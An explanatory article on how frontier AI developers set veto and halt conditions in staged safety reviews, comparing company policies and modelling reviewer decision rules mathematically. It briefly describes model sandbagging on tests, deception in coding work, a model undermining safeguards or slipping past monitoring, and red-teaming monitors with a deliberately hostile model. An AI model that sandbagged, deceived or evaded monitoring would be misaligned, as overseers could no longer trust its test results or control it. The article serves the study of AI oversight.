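# Veto and halt conditions in multi-stage AI safety review

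## How a staged safety review works and what a veto condition is

AI companies review a new model in stages before they release it. Employees and outside testers look for dangerous abilities and bad behaviour, engineers add protections, and someone with authority then decides whether the public may use the model. Many of the largest developers have published policies for this process. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compares twelve of them. Nine include conditions under which the company will hold back a release, and eight include conditions under which it will stop developing the model.

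Most of these rules concern extreme harm, not rude or mistaken answers. Severe harm in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the safety policy of the company behind ChatGPT, means thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. (OpenAI was rewriting that policy in August 2026, as Constantin reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026), so its details may have changed since.)

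A *gate* is a point in the review that a model must pass before it moves on, for example to internal use or public release. A *finding* is a result that the people who decide receive from a test, an evaluator or a reviewer. A *veto condition* is a finding or refusal that keeps a model from passing a gate, however good the other results are. A *halt condition* is a finding that stops something already under way, such as training, internal use or a live service.

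### One model's path

Testing starts while the model is still in training. Engineers save copies of it (checkpoints) and run mostly automated tests on some of them. The testers report to the company's safety staff, and senior management can order a halt. A company may need to halt training at this stage because a dangerous model is a risk even before release, since a thief could copy its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. A halt may have no set end date. In August 2026, OpenAI had not said when its largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) would resume, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*.

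Employees usually get a new model before customers do, so the next gate comes before internal use. Employees have the model write code and run experiments, some of which go into building its successor, and a model with that access could do damage that customers never see. Google DeepMind requires an internal governance body to approve a safety case before it uses certain models internally on a large scale. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Outsiders know little about how other companies make this decision. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, cite researchers who suspect that formal governance of internal use may be largely absent.

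The full tests for dangerous capabilities come next. Testers compare the model with a *capability threshold*, a level of dangerous ability at which a policy requires stronger safeguards or no release. A common threshold is the ability to give a novice meaningful help in making a known biological weapon. To see the model at its most capable, testers use a version that rarely refuses and give it the best tools available. OpenAI starts with automated tests and sets in advance the scores that indicate a model may have crossed a threshold. If the results leave doubt, testers do slower work, such as laboratory studies or attacks by human experts. The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of company leaders, receives a report of the results and decides whether the model has crossed the threshold. It uses what OpenAI calls "holistic judgment", so the decision does not depend on a test score alone.

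Alignment tests address a different risk, that the model will act against the wishes of its developers or users without anyone having asked it to. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report on a model from September 2026, describes tests of whether the model respected warnings, whether it deceived users about its coding work, and whether it left alone a honeypot, a tempting target planted by the testers. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, and Apollo Research, a testing organisation, ran their own evaluations. Outside evaluators like these normally report findings and have no vote.

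If the model has crossed a threshold, the company must show that its safeguards work. These include training the model to refuse harmful requests, monitoring what users do with it, and limiting access to people the company trusts. Testers try to break each safeguard, then report the *residual risk*, the risk that remains after safeguards are in place. The release decision depends more on this risk than on the model's raw ability.

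At the release gate, the people with authority over the release consider the testers' reports. OpenAI's advisory group can recommend release, ask for more tests, or judge the safeguards too weak and propose better ones. The chief executive or a delegate then decides, and the board can reverse the decision. At Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, the chief executive decides together with an official who oversees the safety policy. METR (2025) followed a similar sequence in a sample policy for a fictional developer: identify the risks, analyse them, and only then decide whether to accept them.

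The review continues after release. Automated filters and human investigators monitor how people use the model, and employees, users, regulators and the press also report problems. An incident team assesses the reports, and the company can tighten the safeguards, restrict access or withdraw the model. Stopping is harder at this stage than at any earlier one because customers may have built products on the model. If the company has published the weights, it cannot take them back.

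### Three kinds of veto

Arrangements called a "veto" differ considerably in who holds the power. In the simplest, a test result blocks release automatically, so nobody has to argue for stopping it. xAI, the developer of the Grok models, set itself two numerical limits of this sort. Before release, a model must answer fewer than 1 in 20 forbidden questions on a biology and chemistry test, and must be dishonest less than half the time on an honesty benchmark called MASK. These limits still depend on human judgement, because people chose the thresholds and wrote the questions, and a company that sets its own pass mark can also change it. xAI's policy describes its thresholds as ones the company "may utilize", which is a weaker commitment than a fixed limit.

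A person or body whose consent the company needs has a different kind of power, since it can block a release by not responding. For example, Google DeepMind cannot release a model that has reached one of its capability thresholds until its governance body finds the safety case adequate. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires consent in only one situation, when the case for going ahead leans heavily on *marginal risk*, the risk a model adds to what other available models already pose. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must then both approve the company's risk report.

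An adviser, however senior, has no veto. OpenAI states that its Safety Advisory Group cannot "filibuster", meaning that management can decide without it. An *override* occurs when someone with higher authority proceeds despite an adverse finding or recommendation. The quickest way to tell a veto from advice is to ask whether the people who want the release can go ahead despite an objection, and what they would have to do first.

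The remaining kind of veto belongs to an outside authority that can forbid a release over the company's objection, as a drug regulator can refuse a new medicine. Legal rules about safety do not always create such a veto. Companies that sign the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI promise to proceed only if they judge the risks acceptable, and California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework. Both bind the company from outside, but the company ordinarily still judges its own model. Anthropic recommends going further by having third parties decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe and which arguments are good enough.

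### Stopping for good and stopping until fixed

In almost all of the AI policies, a veto condition stops a model's development or release only until adequate safeguards are in place, though a veto could in principle be permanent. Microsoft promises to pause "until the point at which mitigation practices evolve to meet the risk". Amazon will withhold a model until it has found and added appropriate safeguards. Even Meta's top category, labelled "stop development", lets work resume once the company has identified adequate protections. Under Anthropic's original 2023 policy, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company also committed to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic replaced that approach in February 2026.

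A halt can be temporary mainly because a model's danger depends on both its abilities and who can access them, and a company can change access without changing the abilities. A model that is too risky for the open internet may be acceptable behind stronger filters, or when limited to a few hundred vetted security researchers. Ziosi and colleagues describe a similar pattern in general risk management, where a developer reduces and reassesses the risk until it is acceptable, and halts the release or recalls the model if it is not. Developers also may not yet know which safeguards would be enough. OpenAI's rule for models at its highest level of danger is to halt development until it has *specified* adequate safeguards, which implies that in 2025 it had not yet worked out what they were. A company that has paid for an expensive training run also has a strong incentive to fix the model rather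 than abandon it.

A stop-until-fixed rule depends heavily on the second review, because whoever may declare the problem solved can end the stop. Under OpenAI's policy, the same executive makes the release decision and accepts the residual risk.

### Proof of danger and failure to rule it out

Rules also differ in what triggers them. Some stop a model only when reviewers have shown that it is dangerous, while others stop it unless reviewers can show that it is not. The gap between these standards is wide because capability tests can be inconclusive. A model that fails easy hacking exercises almost certainly cannot break into a well-defended system, but one that passes all of them might or might not be able to. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet its legal duties, likewise says that a low score on such tests can rule out a capability but a high score does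 not establish it. A single round of testing also gives only a lower bound on what a model can do, since users may later find better ways to draw out its capabilities. A capable model can therefore go for some time without anyone having proof that it is dangerous or that it is not.

Astra, the OpenAI model whose system card appeared above, is a public example of a model in that zone. On 7 August 2026, after a few days of internal tests and expert opinions, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities. It paused work and slowed the model down, as Constantin reported in *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* (2026). On 1 September, with more evidence, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* that the model did meet the threshold because, given the right tools, it could find unknown security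 holes in many well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them without human direction. A rule that required proof could not have triggered a pause until then, 25 days after the first announcement.

A doubt-based rule can halt a company because it has not tested for a danger, whereas a proof-based rule lets the company carry on because there is no finding against it. Magic, a developer of coding models, adopted a doubt-based rule: if its models pass certain benchmark scores before it has adequate tests for dangerous capabilities, it halts development until the tests are ready. Raising doubt is much easier than proving danger, so such a rule will also halt models that would have done no harm. It also needs a limit on how much doubt justifies a halt, because no finite set of tests can exclude every danger.

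### Four test results and three decision rules

Real reviews produce many findings at once, and someone has to combine them. Suppose a company tests its model, Heron, four times with all safeguards on. Reviewers score each result from −10 (alarming) to +10 (reassuring).

| What the testers examined | Result | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Help with biological weapons | Adverse: experts got usable instructions past the filters | −8 |
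| Help with cyberattacks | Clear | +6 |
| Deception and sabotage | Clear | +5 |
| Hijacking by instructions hidden in web pages | Clear | +4 |

Under a *single-veto rule*, one adverse finding stops the release, so every reviewer and test must clear the model first. The company cannot release Heron until it has fixed the filters and repeated the test.

Under a *majority rule*, the release stops only if more than half of the reviewers or tests give an adverse result. Three of Heron's four results are clear, so it is released to everyone.

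*Weighted judgement* adds up all findings, weighted by reliability or importance, so good results can offset bad ones. Suppose the company agreed beforehand that a total above +5 means public release, a total below −5 means no release, and anything between means release to vetted customers only. The reviewers trust the biological test most and count it double. The total is then 15 minus 16, or −1, so Heron goes to vetted customers. This decision depends heavily on the weights. Counting all four tests equally would have given +7 and a public release, while counting the biological test three times would have given −9 and no release.

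This example supports the single-veto rule because Heron's good behaviour on cyberattacks does nothing for the people a biological weapon would kill, yet a summed score lets one offset the other. A majority vote makes more sense when four reviewers judge the same question than when four tests cover separate hazards. But the biological finding might be wrong, perhaps because the instructions looked usable to the testers but would have failed in any real laboratory. The single-veto rule would then have produced a *false positive* by stopping a model whose risk was acceptable. If the finding was right, the majority rule would have produced a *false negative* by releasing a model whose risk was unacceptable.

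Established risk management sometimes allows a risk in one place in exchange for an equal or greater reduction in risk elsewhere. Ziosi and colleagues found that AI developers mostly judge each risk separately and don't state how they combine the judgements. They consider it an open question whether one unacceptable risk should make the whole model unacceptable.

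## Which findings stop a release under company policies, and who decides

Company policies differ on whether one unacceptable risk should stop a model. OpenAI separately judges each hazard it tracks, so under its rules Heron's clean result on cyberattacks could not make up for its failure on biological weapons. Anthropic also assesses each threat, but it then makes a final, overall judgement of whether the benefits of its models justify the risks, and in that judgement good findings can offset bad ones.

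Anthropic and OpenAI both revise their rules often. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* took effect on 8 July 2026, the fourth revision since a complete rewrite in February. Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on 2 December. OpenAI has two policies. The *Preparedness Framework* (version 2, April 2025) covers the most serious dangers, and the *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) explains how the company meets its duties under Californian and European law. When OpenAI (2026) published the *Frontier Governance Framework*, it called the *Preparedness Framework* "the foundation" of its approach. Constantin reported that by August the company had decided the *Preparedness Framework* no longer fitted the systems it was building and had begun to rewrite it. OpenAI was still applying it on 1 September, when it classified Astra as the first model at the framework's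 highest level of danger.

### The dangers that count

OpenAI's rules for holding back a model apply to three "tracked categories": biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI self-improvement (a model's ability to speed up AI research). OpenAI adds a danger to the list only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, and new compared with what people could do with the tools of 2021. The harm must also be either immediate or impossible to repair. Persuasion did not meet these criteria, so in 2025 OpenAI removed it from the framework and chose to handle it through usage rules and misuse investigations.

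Some other worrying traits affect the release decision indirectly. A model might deliberately do badly on a test, which researchers call sandbagging. Testers must then find a way around the behaviour or assume the highest score the model could plausibly have reached. If a model with dangerous abilities also tends to undermine its safeguards, the company must show that the safeguards would hold anyway.

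Each tracked category has two capability thresholds. A model is *High* if it significantly increases an existing danger, and *Critical* if it creates an unprecedented kind of danger. In biology, a model is High if it helps a novice make a known weapon. It is Critical if it lets an expert develop something as dangerous as the worst known agents, or if it can make a biological threat from start to finish without human help. For self-improvement, one sign of Critical is that a model produces a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time this took in 2024, and keeps doing so for several months.

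OpenAI cannot release a model rated High until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. For a model rated Critical, the company also needs safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release, and must halt further development until it has specified them. The requirements for High self-improvement are lighter, since the specific guideline calls for stronger security but does not mention safeguards against misuse.

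The *Frontier Governance Framework* covers risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident, a much lower threshold than the older policy's thousands of deaths or serious injuries. It also adds two hazards, harmful manipulation and loss of control. If the residual risk is above an acceptable level, OpenAI will not release the model without further safeguards. This is the clearest veto condition in either document, but OpenAI does not say at what probability a risk becomes unacceptable. A finding about manipulation is unlikely to stop a release, because OpenAI has not worked out risk levels for manipulation and thinks that monitoring after release may address it better than testing beforehand.

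Anthropic's policy has four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons. One is whether a model can significantly help people with basic technical training, and the other is whether it can replace the rare experts a well-funded team would need to create a new weapon. The third threshold covers AI systems that people rely on heavily and that could plausibly commit sabotage with catastrophic results. The fourth covers automated research, especially AI research.

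Anthropic admits that its automated research threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize", and has clarified or revised the definition twice since February. A model crosses the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The threshold is also met if the company observes or expects AI progress at double the normal rate, with automation as a plausible main cause and further acceleration likely. Doubling means two years of progress in one, so if normal progress multiplied a model's effective computing power by 9 in a year, a doubled rate would multiply it by 81.

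Crossing one of these thresholds does not in itself stop a release. For each threshold, Anthropic lists its own plans in one column and its recommendations for the whole industry in another. The demanding standard, a strong argument that catastrophe has not become significantly more likely, is among the recommendations. Anthropic itself plans to maintain certain protections, carry out research projects and report on the risks. Apart from some clauses that depend on what competitors are doing, the policy has no rule that a given finding must delay a model.

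The table sets out the main conditions in the two companies' policies.

| Policy and finding | Gate | Required response | Who decides | Possible override |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework*: High capability | Public release | Hold the model until safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk | Chief executive or a delegate, advised by the Safety Advisory Group | Management can reject the advice, and the board can reverse management |
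| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework*: Critical capability | Further development | Halt until the company has specified adequate safeguards | As above | As above |
| OpenAI, *Frontier Governance Framework*: residual risk above the acceptable level | Public release | Hold the model until further safeguards reduce the risk | As above | As above |
| Anthropic, *Responsible Scaling Policy*: any finding in a risk report | Development and release plans | None fixed in advance | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | None named; the Board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust learn of the decision afterwards |
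| Anthropic, *Responsible Scaling Policy*: the case for proceeding relies heavily on marginal risk | Development and release plans | Obtain explicit approval of the risk report | Board and Long-Term Benefit Trust, in addition to the two officials above | None named |

Google DeepMind's rule that a governance body must find the safety case adequate most resembles the last row, because release requires someone's approval. Meta's "stop development" category is closer to OpenAI's Critical level, because the label requires a halt and the company decides when the label applies and when its protections are good enough to resume.

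### OpenAI's approval chain

OpenAI begins a review by checking whether its policy applies. The policy covers every frontier model the company plans to release, as well as agents that substantially advance the state of the art, even if only employees use them. A major change to an existing model, such as publishing its weights, can trigger another review. In unclear cases, the Safety Advisory Group makes the final decision. The group also approves the threat models, which describe how a capability could lead to severe harm.

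Staff then test the model and send the group the results in a Capabilities Report. If the group concludes that the model has crossed a threshold, staff also prepare a Safeguards Report. It describes each way the harm could occur, the safeguards against it, the evidence that they work, and the remaining risk.

The group now has to judge whether the safeguards are sufficient. OpenAI tells it to consider the model's capability level, the potential harm, the strength of the safeguards, and the baseline risk from other companies' models. The group may ask independent experts for an opinion. It can propose a more limited release as well as better safeguards, and it should keep its proposals "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible".

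OpenAI's leadership, meaning the chief executive or a delegate, can approve or reject the recommendation. Leadership also appoints the group's members and its chair, who makes any final decision the group needs. Members serve for one year and leadership may reappoint them, but the framework does not prevent it from dropping a member whose advice it disliked.

The board oversees management. Its Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports, but the framework gives the power to reverse a decision to the board as a whole, which may also order a different course of action. The board can therefore stop a release, but management's decision stands unless the board acts.

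How OpenAI organizes the staff who supply the evidence has been in dispute since the summer of 2026. The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, at the end of July. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI denied this on 18 August. A spokesperson said that the team still existed and that leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The newspaper has not withdrawn its report. In both accounts, separate senior people are now responsible for the separate hazards.

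The formal approval chain can work without a Preparedness team, because the advisory group receives the reports regardless of who writes them. But Constantin points out that no single team now has the whole picture. This matters most for dangers that cross categories. OpenAI's framework warns that a model with strong hacking skills and enough autonomy could get past the company's monitoring, making every other risk harder to track. A biology specialist might rely on that monitoring without knowing what the cybersecurity tests found. The advisory group is now the most obvious place for someone to notice the connection.

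### Tests before employees use a model

A *blocking evaluation* is a test that a model must pass before the next stage can begin. A blocking evaluation before internal use is meant to keep a badly behaved model away from the company's code and computers. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, a November 2026 account of the company's safety measures, places alignment tests and close monitoring at this stage. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) also covers a review before internal deployment.

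OpenAI's 2025 framework already had a narrower requirement of this sort. If a model has High cyber capability, the company must have safeguards against misalignment before it uses the model internally on a large scale. OpenAI can support its case with several kinds of claim:

- the model cannot carry out a long harmful task by itself;
- it applies human values in unfamiliar situations;
- it reliably follows instructions that rule out serious harm;
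- human and automated monitoring would catch it in time;
- it lacks the access or permissions it would need.

Experts test the claim about values by creating situations that might draw out bad behaviour, and they count any deception or other harmful action as evidence of misalignment. They can test the monitoring by training a deliberately hostile model, or playing one themselves, and measuring how often the monitors detect it.

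However, OpenAI needs only one of these claims for each plausible route to harm. A model could fail the test of its values and still reach employees if the company showed that monitoring or restricted access would contain it. The 2025 requirement is therefore for an adequate overall case, and the alignment test is one piece of evidence that becomes a veto condition only if no other argument can take its place.

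Even a strict test blocks only the behaviour it is designed to detect. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* describes a model, trained for very long tasks, that a limited number of employees had begun to use. It failed in ways that the existing tests had not captured. Because those tests had not stopped the model before use, the company had to rely on a halt condition. It paused access, built new tests from the failures, added monitoring that follows a task from beginning to end, and then restored limited access.

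OpenAI has also added controls at the training stage. It trains models without an internet connection, and the work stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). For research systems, OpenAI can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. The internet rule is closer to a purely mechanical halt condition than anything in the company's two frameworks, because its trigger is a single observable event that nobody has to weigh against the model's good results.

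Since August 2026, OpenAI has also required monitoring as a condition of reinforcement learning on its most capable models, with the aim of raising an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity, as Constantin reported. An alert does not have to end the training run. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September, argues that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of this kind. OpenAI was still working on a framework to turn that idea into a rule.

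### Anthropic's approval chain

Anthropic organises its decisions around a risk report, which covers all the models it has released and some that only its employees use. The procedure has these steps:

1. The company's experts assess the risks and draft the report.
2. Colleagues look for weak methods, gaps in the analysis and missing evidence. Anthropic usually asks trusted outsiders for comments too.
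3. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, receive the report together with the feedback. They decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for development and release.
4. They promptly send their decision, the report and the internal feedback to the Board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust.
5. If marginal risk plays a major role in the decision to go ahead, the Board and the Trust must explicitly approve the report as well.

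The Responsible Scaling Officer has more formal power than OpenAI's advisory group. The officer's duties include approving relevant decisions to develop or release a model, so a refusal should block them. But the officer is an employee. Under the policy, the officer and the chief executive make "the ultimate determination", and there is no procedure for a disagreement between them.

The risk report also does not work well as a gate, because Anthropic publishes one every three to six months and a new model does not have to wait for the next. If the company releases a model that is significantly more capable than those it has already analysed in public, it must publish a separate analysis. For a model that only employees use, it must do so within 30 days of determining that the model poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds. In the next full report, Anthropic reviews whether the decision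 to use the model internally still appears reasonable. The officer's approval is therefore the actual gate for an individual model, and much of the written review may come later.

The policy's clearest consent requirement is joint approval by the Board and the Trust, but its trigger is vague. If Anthropic concludes that AI systems like its own pose a high risk to the world, and justifies going ahead *partly* by arguing that its own models add little to that risk, the report must discuss competitors, the benefits of continuing, and what the company has done to warn the public and policymakers. The Board and the Trust have to approve only if that argument plays a *major* role. The policy gives no measure for distinguishing a major role from a lesser one, and it leaves judgement calls about interpretation to the Responsible Scaling Officer. The officer is also one of the two people whose decision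 would need approval, and so has considerable influence over whether approval is required.

According to Anthropic (2026), since April 2026 the Trust can also request an outside review of a risk report, and it must approve the reviewers. They must have no financial interest in the company and no close personal ties to anyone there. Anthropic gives them a nearly complete report and asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. Their comments can embarrass the company, but the reviewers cannot block a release, and their review may end after the Board and the Trust have finished theirs. Anthropic hopes to have the outside review finish first and may later require this.

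Changes to the policy itself need the Board's approval but only consultation with the Trust. The Board could therefore remove the Trust's veto over marginal-risk decisions without the Trust's consent.

Anthropic's employees provide a weaker check. At least 200 receive the full risk report, and staff can report possible violations anonymously. If a complaint concerns the Responsible Scaling Officer, at least one Board member receives it. About once a year, an outside firm examines whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, but it does not judge whether the decisions were right.

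### Real vetoes and thresholds that contain a judgement

Few of these provisions let someone stop a release against the wishes of senior management. Anthropic's Board and Trust can do so in the one situation where the policy requires their approval. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer also appears to have a veto, but this depends on an untested reading of the word "and" in the policy. OpenAI's board can stop a release, but only if it intervenes. Management may reject the advice of the Safety Advisory Group, the outside experts and Anthropic's external reviewers.

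OpenAI's High and Critical thresholds each act as a single veto across hazards. Once the company accepts that a model has crossed one, the consequence is strict, and good results on other hazards do not cancel it. Within each hazard, people must first weigh the evidence to decide whether the model has crossed the threshold and whether the safeguards are sufficient. To reach Critical in cybersecurity, for example, a model must be able to find and exploit unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems", but the framework does not define how many systems are enough or how well defended they must be.

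OpenAI's framework also leaves room for judgement about the response. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) described the framework as a commitment to pause development at Critical, but the framework does not define "further development", so the 2025 text could be read as requiring either a complete or a partial stop. In August 2026, with Astra possibly at that level, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. It also kept its largest planned run on hold but continued smaller-scale training, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, but it announced the rewrite 11 days after it first said that Astra might have reached that level.

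The history of Anthropic's policy shows good reasons to leave room for judgement. An early version had a threshold for models that could copy themselves and survive without human help, and crossing it would have triggered stronger protections automatically. In October 2024 Anthropic changed this threshold to a "checkpoint" because it had concluded that these abilities did not need the stronger protections. Reaching the checkpoint would instead lead to more testing and faster preparation of those protections. Anthropic also stopped relying on tests chosen in advance, arguing that they could miss new dangers or be much more cautious than the threshold required. Some of the resulting stops under the old rule would have been false positives.

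Judgement can also make a company more careful. OpenAI reports that it has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence that they had. Under a fixed score limit, any of those models that scored below the limit would have passed.

Outsiders can no longer easily tell whether a company has kept its promise when its policy requires a "strong argument" instead of setting a maximum score. Anyone who sees a score can check it against the limit, but two honest reviewers may disagree about whether an argument is strong. Anthropic acknowledges that one developer's idea of good risk assessment may be very different from another's. In February 2026 it decided that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for AI research, but admitted at the time that ruling this out confidently was becoming harder and required assessments "more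 subjective than we would like".

A policy could keep expert judgement and still contain a real veto if it separated the finding from the decision to release. For example, OpenAI's advisory group could still use holistic judgement to decide whether a model was Critical or its safeguards were too weak. Management would have to follow the group's conclusion until the group withdrew it, and could not replace the group's members in the meantime.

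## One veto, majority and weighted judgement compared mathematically

Even if management had to follow an expert group's conclusion, the group would still need a rule for disagreements among its members. Suppose several reviewers answer the same question, whether a model's risk is unacceptable, and each one either objects or clears the model. If few objections are enough to stop a release, fewer dangerous models get through but more safe ones are held back. Probability theory can put numbers on that trade-off and identify the best rule for given losses. (Tests of *different* hazards, like the four that Heron took, combine differently.)

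### The chance that enough reviewers object

Let n be the number of reviewers and q the probability that any one of them objects. If they make their mistakes independently, the probability that a particular set of j reviewers objects while the others clear the model is qʲ(1 − q)ⁿ⁻ʲ. The number of such sets is "n choose j", the number of ways to pick j people out of n. Adding up every case with k or more objections gives

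P(at least k of n object) = Σ (n choose j) × qʲ × (1 − q)ⁿ⁻ʲ, summed over j = k, k + 1, …, n.

In an illustrative case, five independent reviewers each object to 80% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones. Under a single-veto rule, a dangerous model gets through only if all five reviewers fail to object, which has a probability of 0.2⁵, or 0.00032, so the rule stops 99.97% of dangerous models. A safe model gets through only if all five clear it, which has a probability of 0.9⁵, or 0.59, so the rule also stops 41% of safe models.

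A majority rule needs at least three objections. For a dangerous model, the formula gives probabilities of 0.2048 for exactly three, 0.4096 for four and 0.3277 for five, or 94.2% in total. For a safe model, the total is 0.86%.

How often each kind of mistake happens also depends on what share of models are dangerous. Suppose 2% are, so 10,000 reviewed models include 200 dangerous and 9,800 safe ones.

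| Objections needed to stop | Dangerous models stopped | Safe models stopped | Dangerous models released, per 10,000 reviewed | Safe models stopped, per 10,000 reviewed | Share of stopped models that were dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (single veto) | 99.97% | 41.0% | 0.06 | 4,013 | 4.7% |
| 2 | 99.3% | 8.1% | 1.3 | 798 | 19.9% |
| 3 (majority) | 94.2% | 0.86% | 11.6 | 84 | 69.2% |
| 4 | 73.7% | 0.05% | 52.5 | 4.5 | 97.0% |
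| 5 (all must object) | 32.8% | 0.001% | 134 | 0.1 | 99.9% |

Under the single-veto rule, about 20 of every 21 stopped models are safe. Most of these false positives come from reducing the number of required objections from two to one, which stops an additional 1.28 dangerous models and 3,215 safe ones per 10,000. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much worse it is to release a dangerous model than to stop a safe one.

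### Choosing the rule from the losses

Let L be the loss from releasing a dangerous model and C the loss from stopping a safe one. If p is the probability that the model is dangerous, given what the reviewers said, then the expected loss is pL from releasing it and (1 − p)C from stopping it. Stopping is better when pL is larger than (1 − p)C, or when L/C is larger than (1 − p)/p. Only the ratio of the two losses matters, so nobody has to put both into dollars to use the rule.

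Bayes' theorem gives p and is easiest to apply to odds. Before the review, the odds that a model is dangerous are 2 to 98, or 1 to 49. An objection is eight times as likely for a dangerous model as for a safe one (0.8 against 0.1), so each objection multiplies the odds by 8. Each clearance multiplies them by 0.2/0.9, or 2/9. After one objection and four clearances, the odds are 1/49 × 8 × (2/9)⁴, or about 1 to 2,512. Stopping on that evidence makes sense only if L is more than about 2,512 times C.

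| Objections out of five | Probability that the model is dangerous | Stopping is better if L/C is above |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001% | 90,419 |
| 1 | 0.04% | 2,512 |
| 2 | 1.4% | 69.8 |
| 3 | 34% | 1.94 |
| 4 | 94.9% | 0.054 |
| 5 | 99.9% | 0.0015 |

A majority rule is therefore best when L/C is between about 2 and 70, and a rule of two objections is best between about 70 and 2,500. From there up to about 90,000, one objection should be enough to stop the release. If releasing a dangerous model is more than about 90,000 times as bad as stopping a safe one, the company should not release the model even if all five reviewers clear it, because the reviewers are fallible and the remaining risk is still too high.

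Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, derived the general version of these break-even points for committees that accept or reject projects. Applied to the five reviewers, their conditions give the same 1.94, 69.8 and 2,512. They assumed that at least one acceptance rule is profitable, which excludes the case where a committee should reject everything. That assumption is reasonable for ordinary investments but much less so for a technology that could kill thousands of people.

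A veto can be justified even if nearly all the models it stops are safe. At an L/C of 10,000, the single-veto rule produces a loss of 4,653C per 10,000 models, compared with 14,238C for two objections and 115,924C for a majority. At an L/C of 1,000, however, the veto's loss is 4,077C and the two-objection rule's is only 2,142C. The fact that a catastrophe is far worse than a delay therefore does not by itself justify letting one objection stop a model.

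The break-even points also depend on the assumptions. If 10% of models were dangerous, the veto would become the best rule at a ratio of about 460. The reviewers' skill matters even more. Each reviewer might object to only 40% of dangerous models, perhaps because the dangerous ability is hard to draw out, and still object to 10% of safe ones. A majority of five would then stop 32% of dangerous models, while a single veto would stop 92%. The veto would be the best rule from a ratio of about 62, but above 372 release would not be justified even if all five reviewers cleared the model. The case for letting one person stop a model is therefore stronger when most reviewers are likely to miss the danger.

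C also depends on what a stop involves. Pausing for a quick repair causes a much smaller loss than abandoning the model. A smaller C raises the ratio and favours the stricter rule. Realistic values for either loss are hard to estimate.

All these figures depend on reviewers judging the same way under every rule. A reviewer who knows that one objection will stop the release may object less readily, which would change both error rates.

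### Reviewers of unequal skill

Counting objections makes sense if the reviewers are equally good. If they are not, the best rule is a form of weighted judgement. Nitzan and Paroush derived the weights in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations* (1982). If the reviewers are independent, one who is right with probability p should have the weight ln(p/(1 − p)), the natural logarithm of the odds of being right.

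| How often the reviewer is right | Weight |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 60% | 0.41 |
| 80% | 1.39 |
| 95% | 2.94 |
| 99% | 4.60 |

A reviewer who does no better than a coin toss gets no weight. To deserve twice the weight of a colleague who is right 80% of the time, a reviewer must be right about 94% of the time.

The original result treated both answers as equally likely beforehand and both mistakes as equally bad. Nitzan and Paroush (1984), in *A General Theorem and Eight Corollaries in Search of Correct Decision*, removed both restrictions by adding two terms to the total. In a safety review, objections count as positive and clearances as negative, and the company should stop the model if

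ln(odds of danger before the review) + ln(L/C) + the sum of the weights

is greater than zero. This is Bayes' theorem again, with logarithms turning the multiplication into addition.

Nitzan and Paroush assumed that each reviewer is equally accurate on safe and dangerous models. The five reviewers in the example are not, so their objections and clearances need different weights. If a reviewer objects to a share d of dangerous models and a share f of safe ones, an objection adds ln(d/f) to the total and a clearance subtracts ln((1 − f)/(1 − d)). With d at 80% and f at 10%, an objection adds 2.08 and a clearance subtracts 1.50. At an L/C of 10,000, one objection and four clearances give −3.89 + 9.21 + 2.08 − 6.02, or +1.38, and the company stops the model. At an L/C of 1,000, the total is −0.92, and the company releases the model.

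A veto is an objection with a weight so large that nothing else in the sum can offset it. As f approaches zero, ln(d/f) grows without limit, while the weight of the same reviewer's clearance stays modest. A reviewer whose objections are never false alarms should therefore have a veto, even if they miss many dangers. An expert who has used the finished model to produce a working attack, and confirmed that it works, comes close to this standard. An expert who only judges that a model's instructions look usable, as in the example of Heron, may not come close to it.

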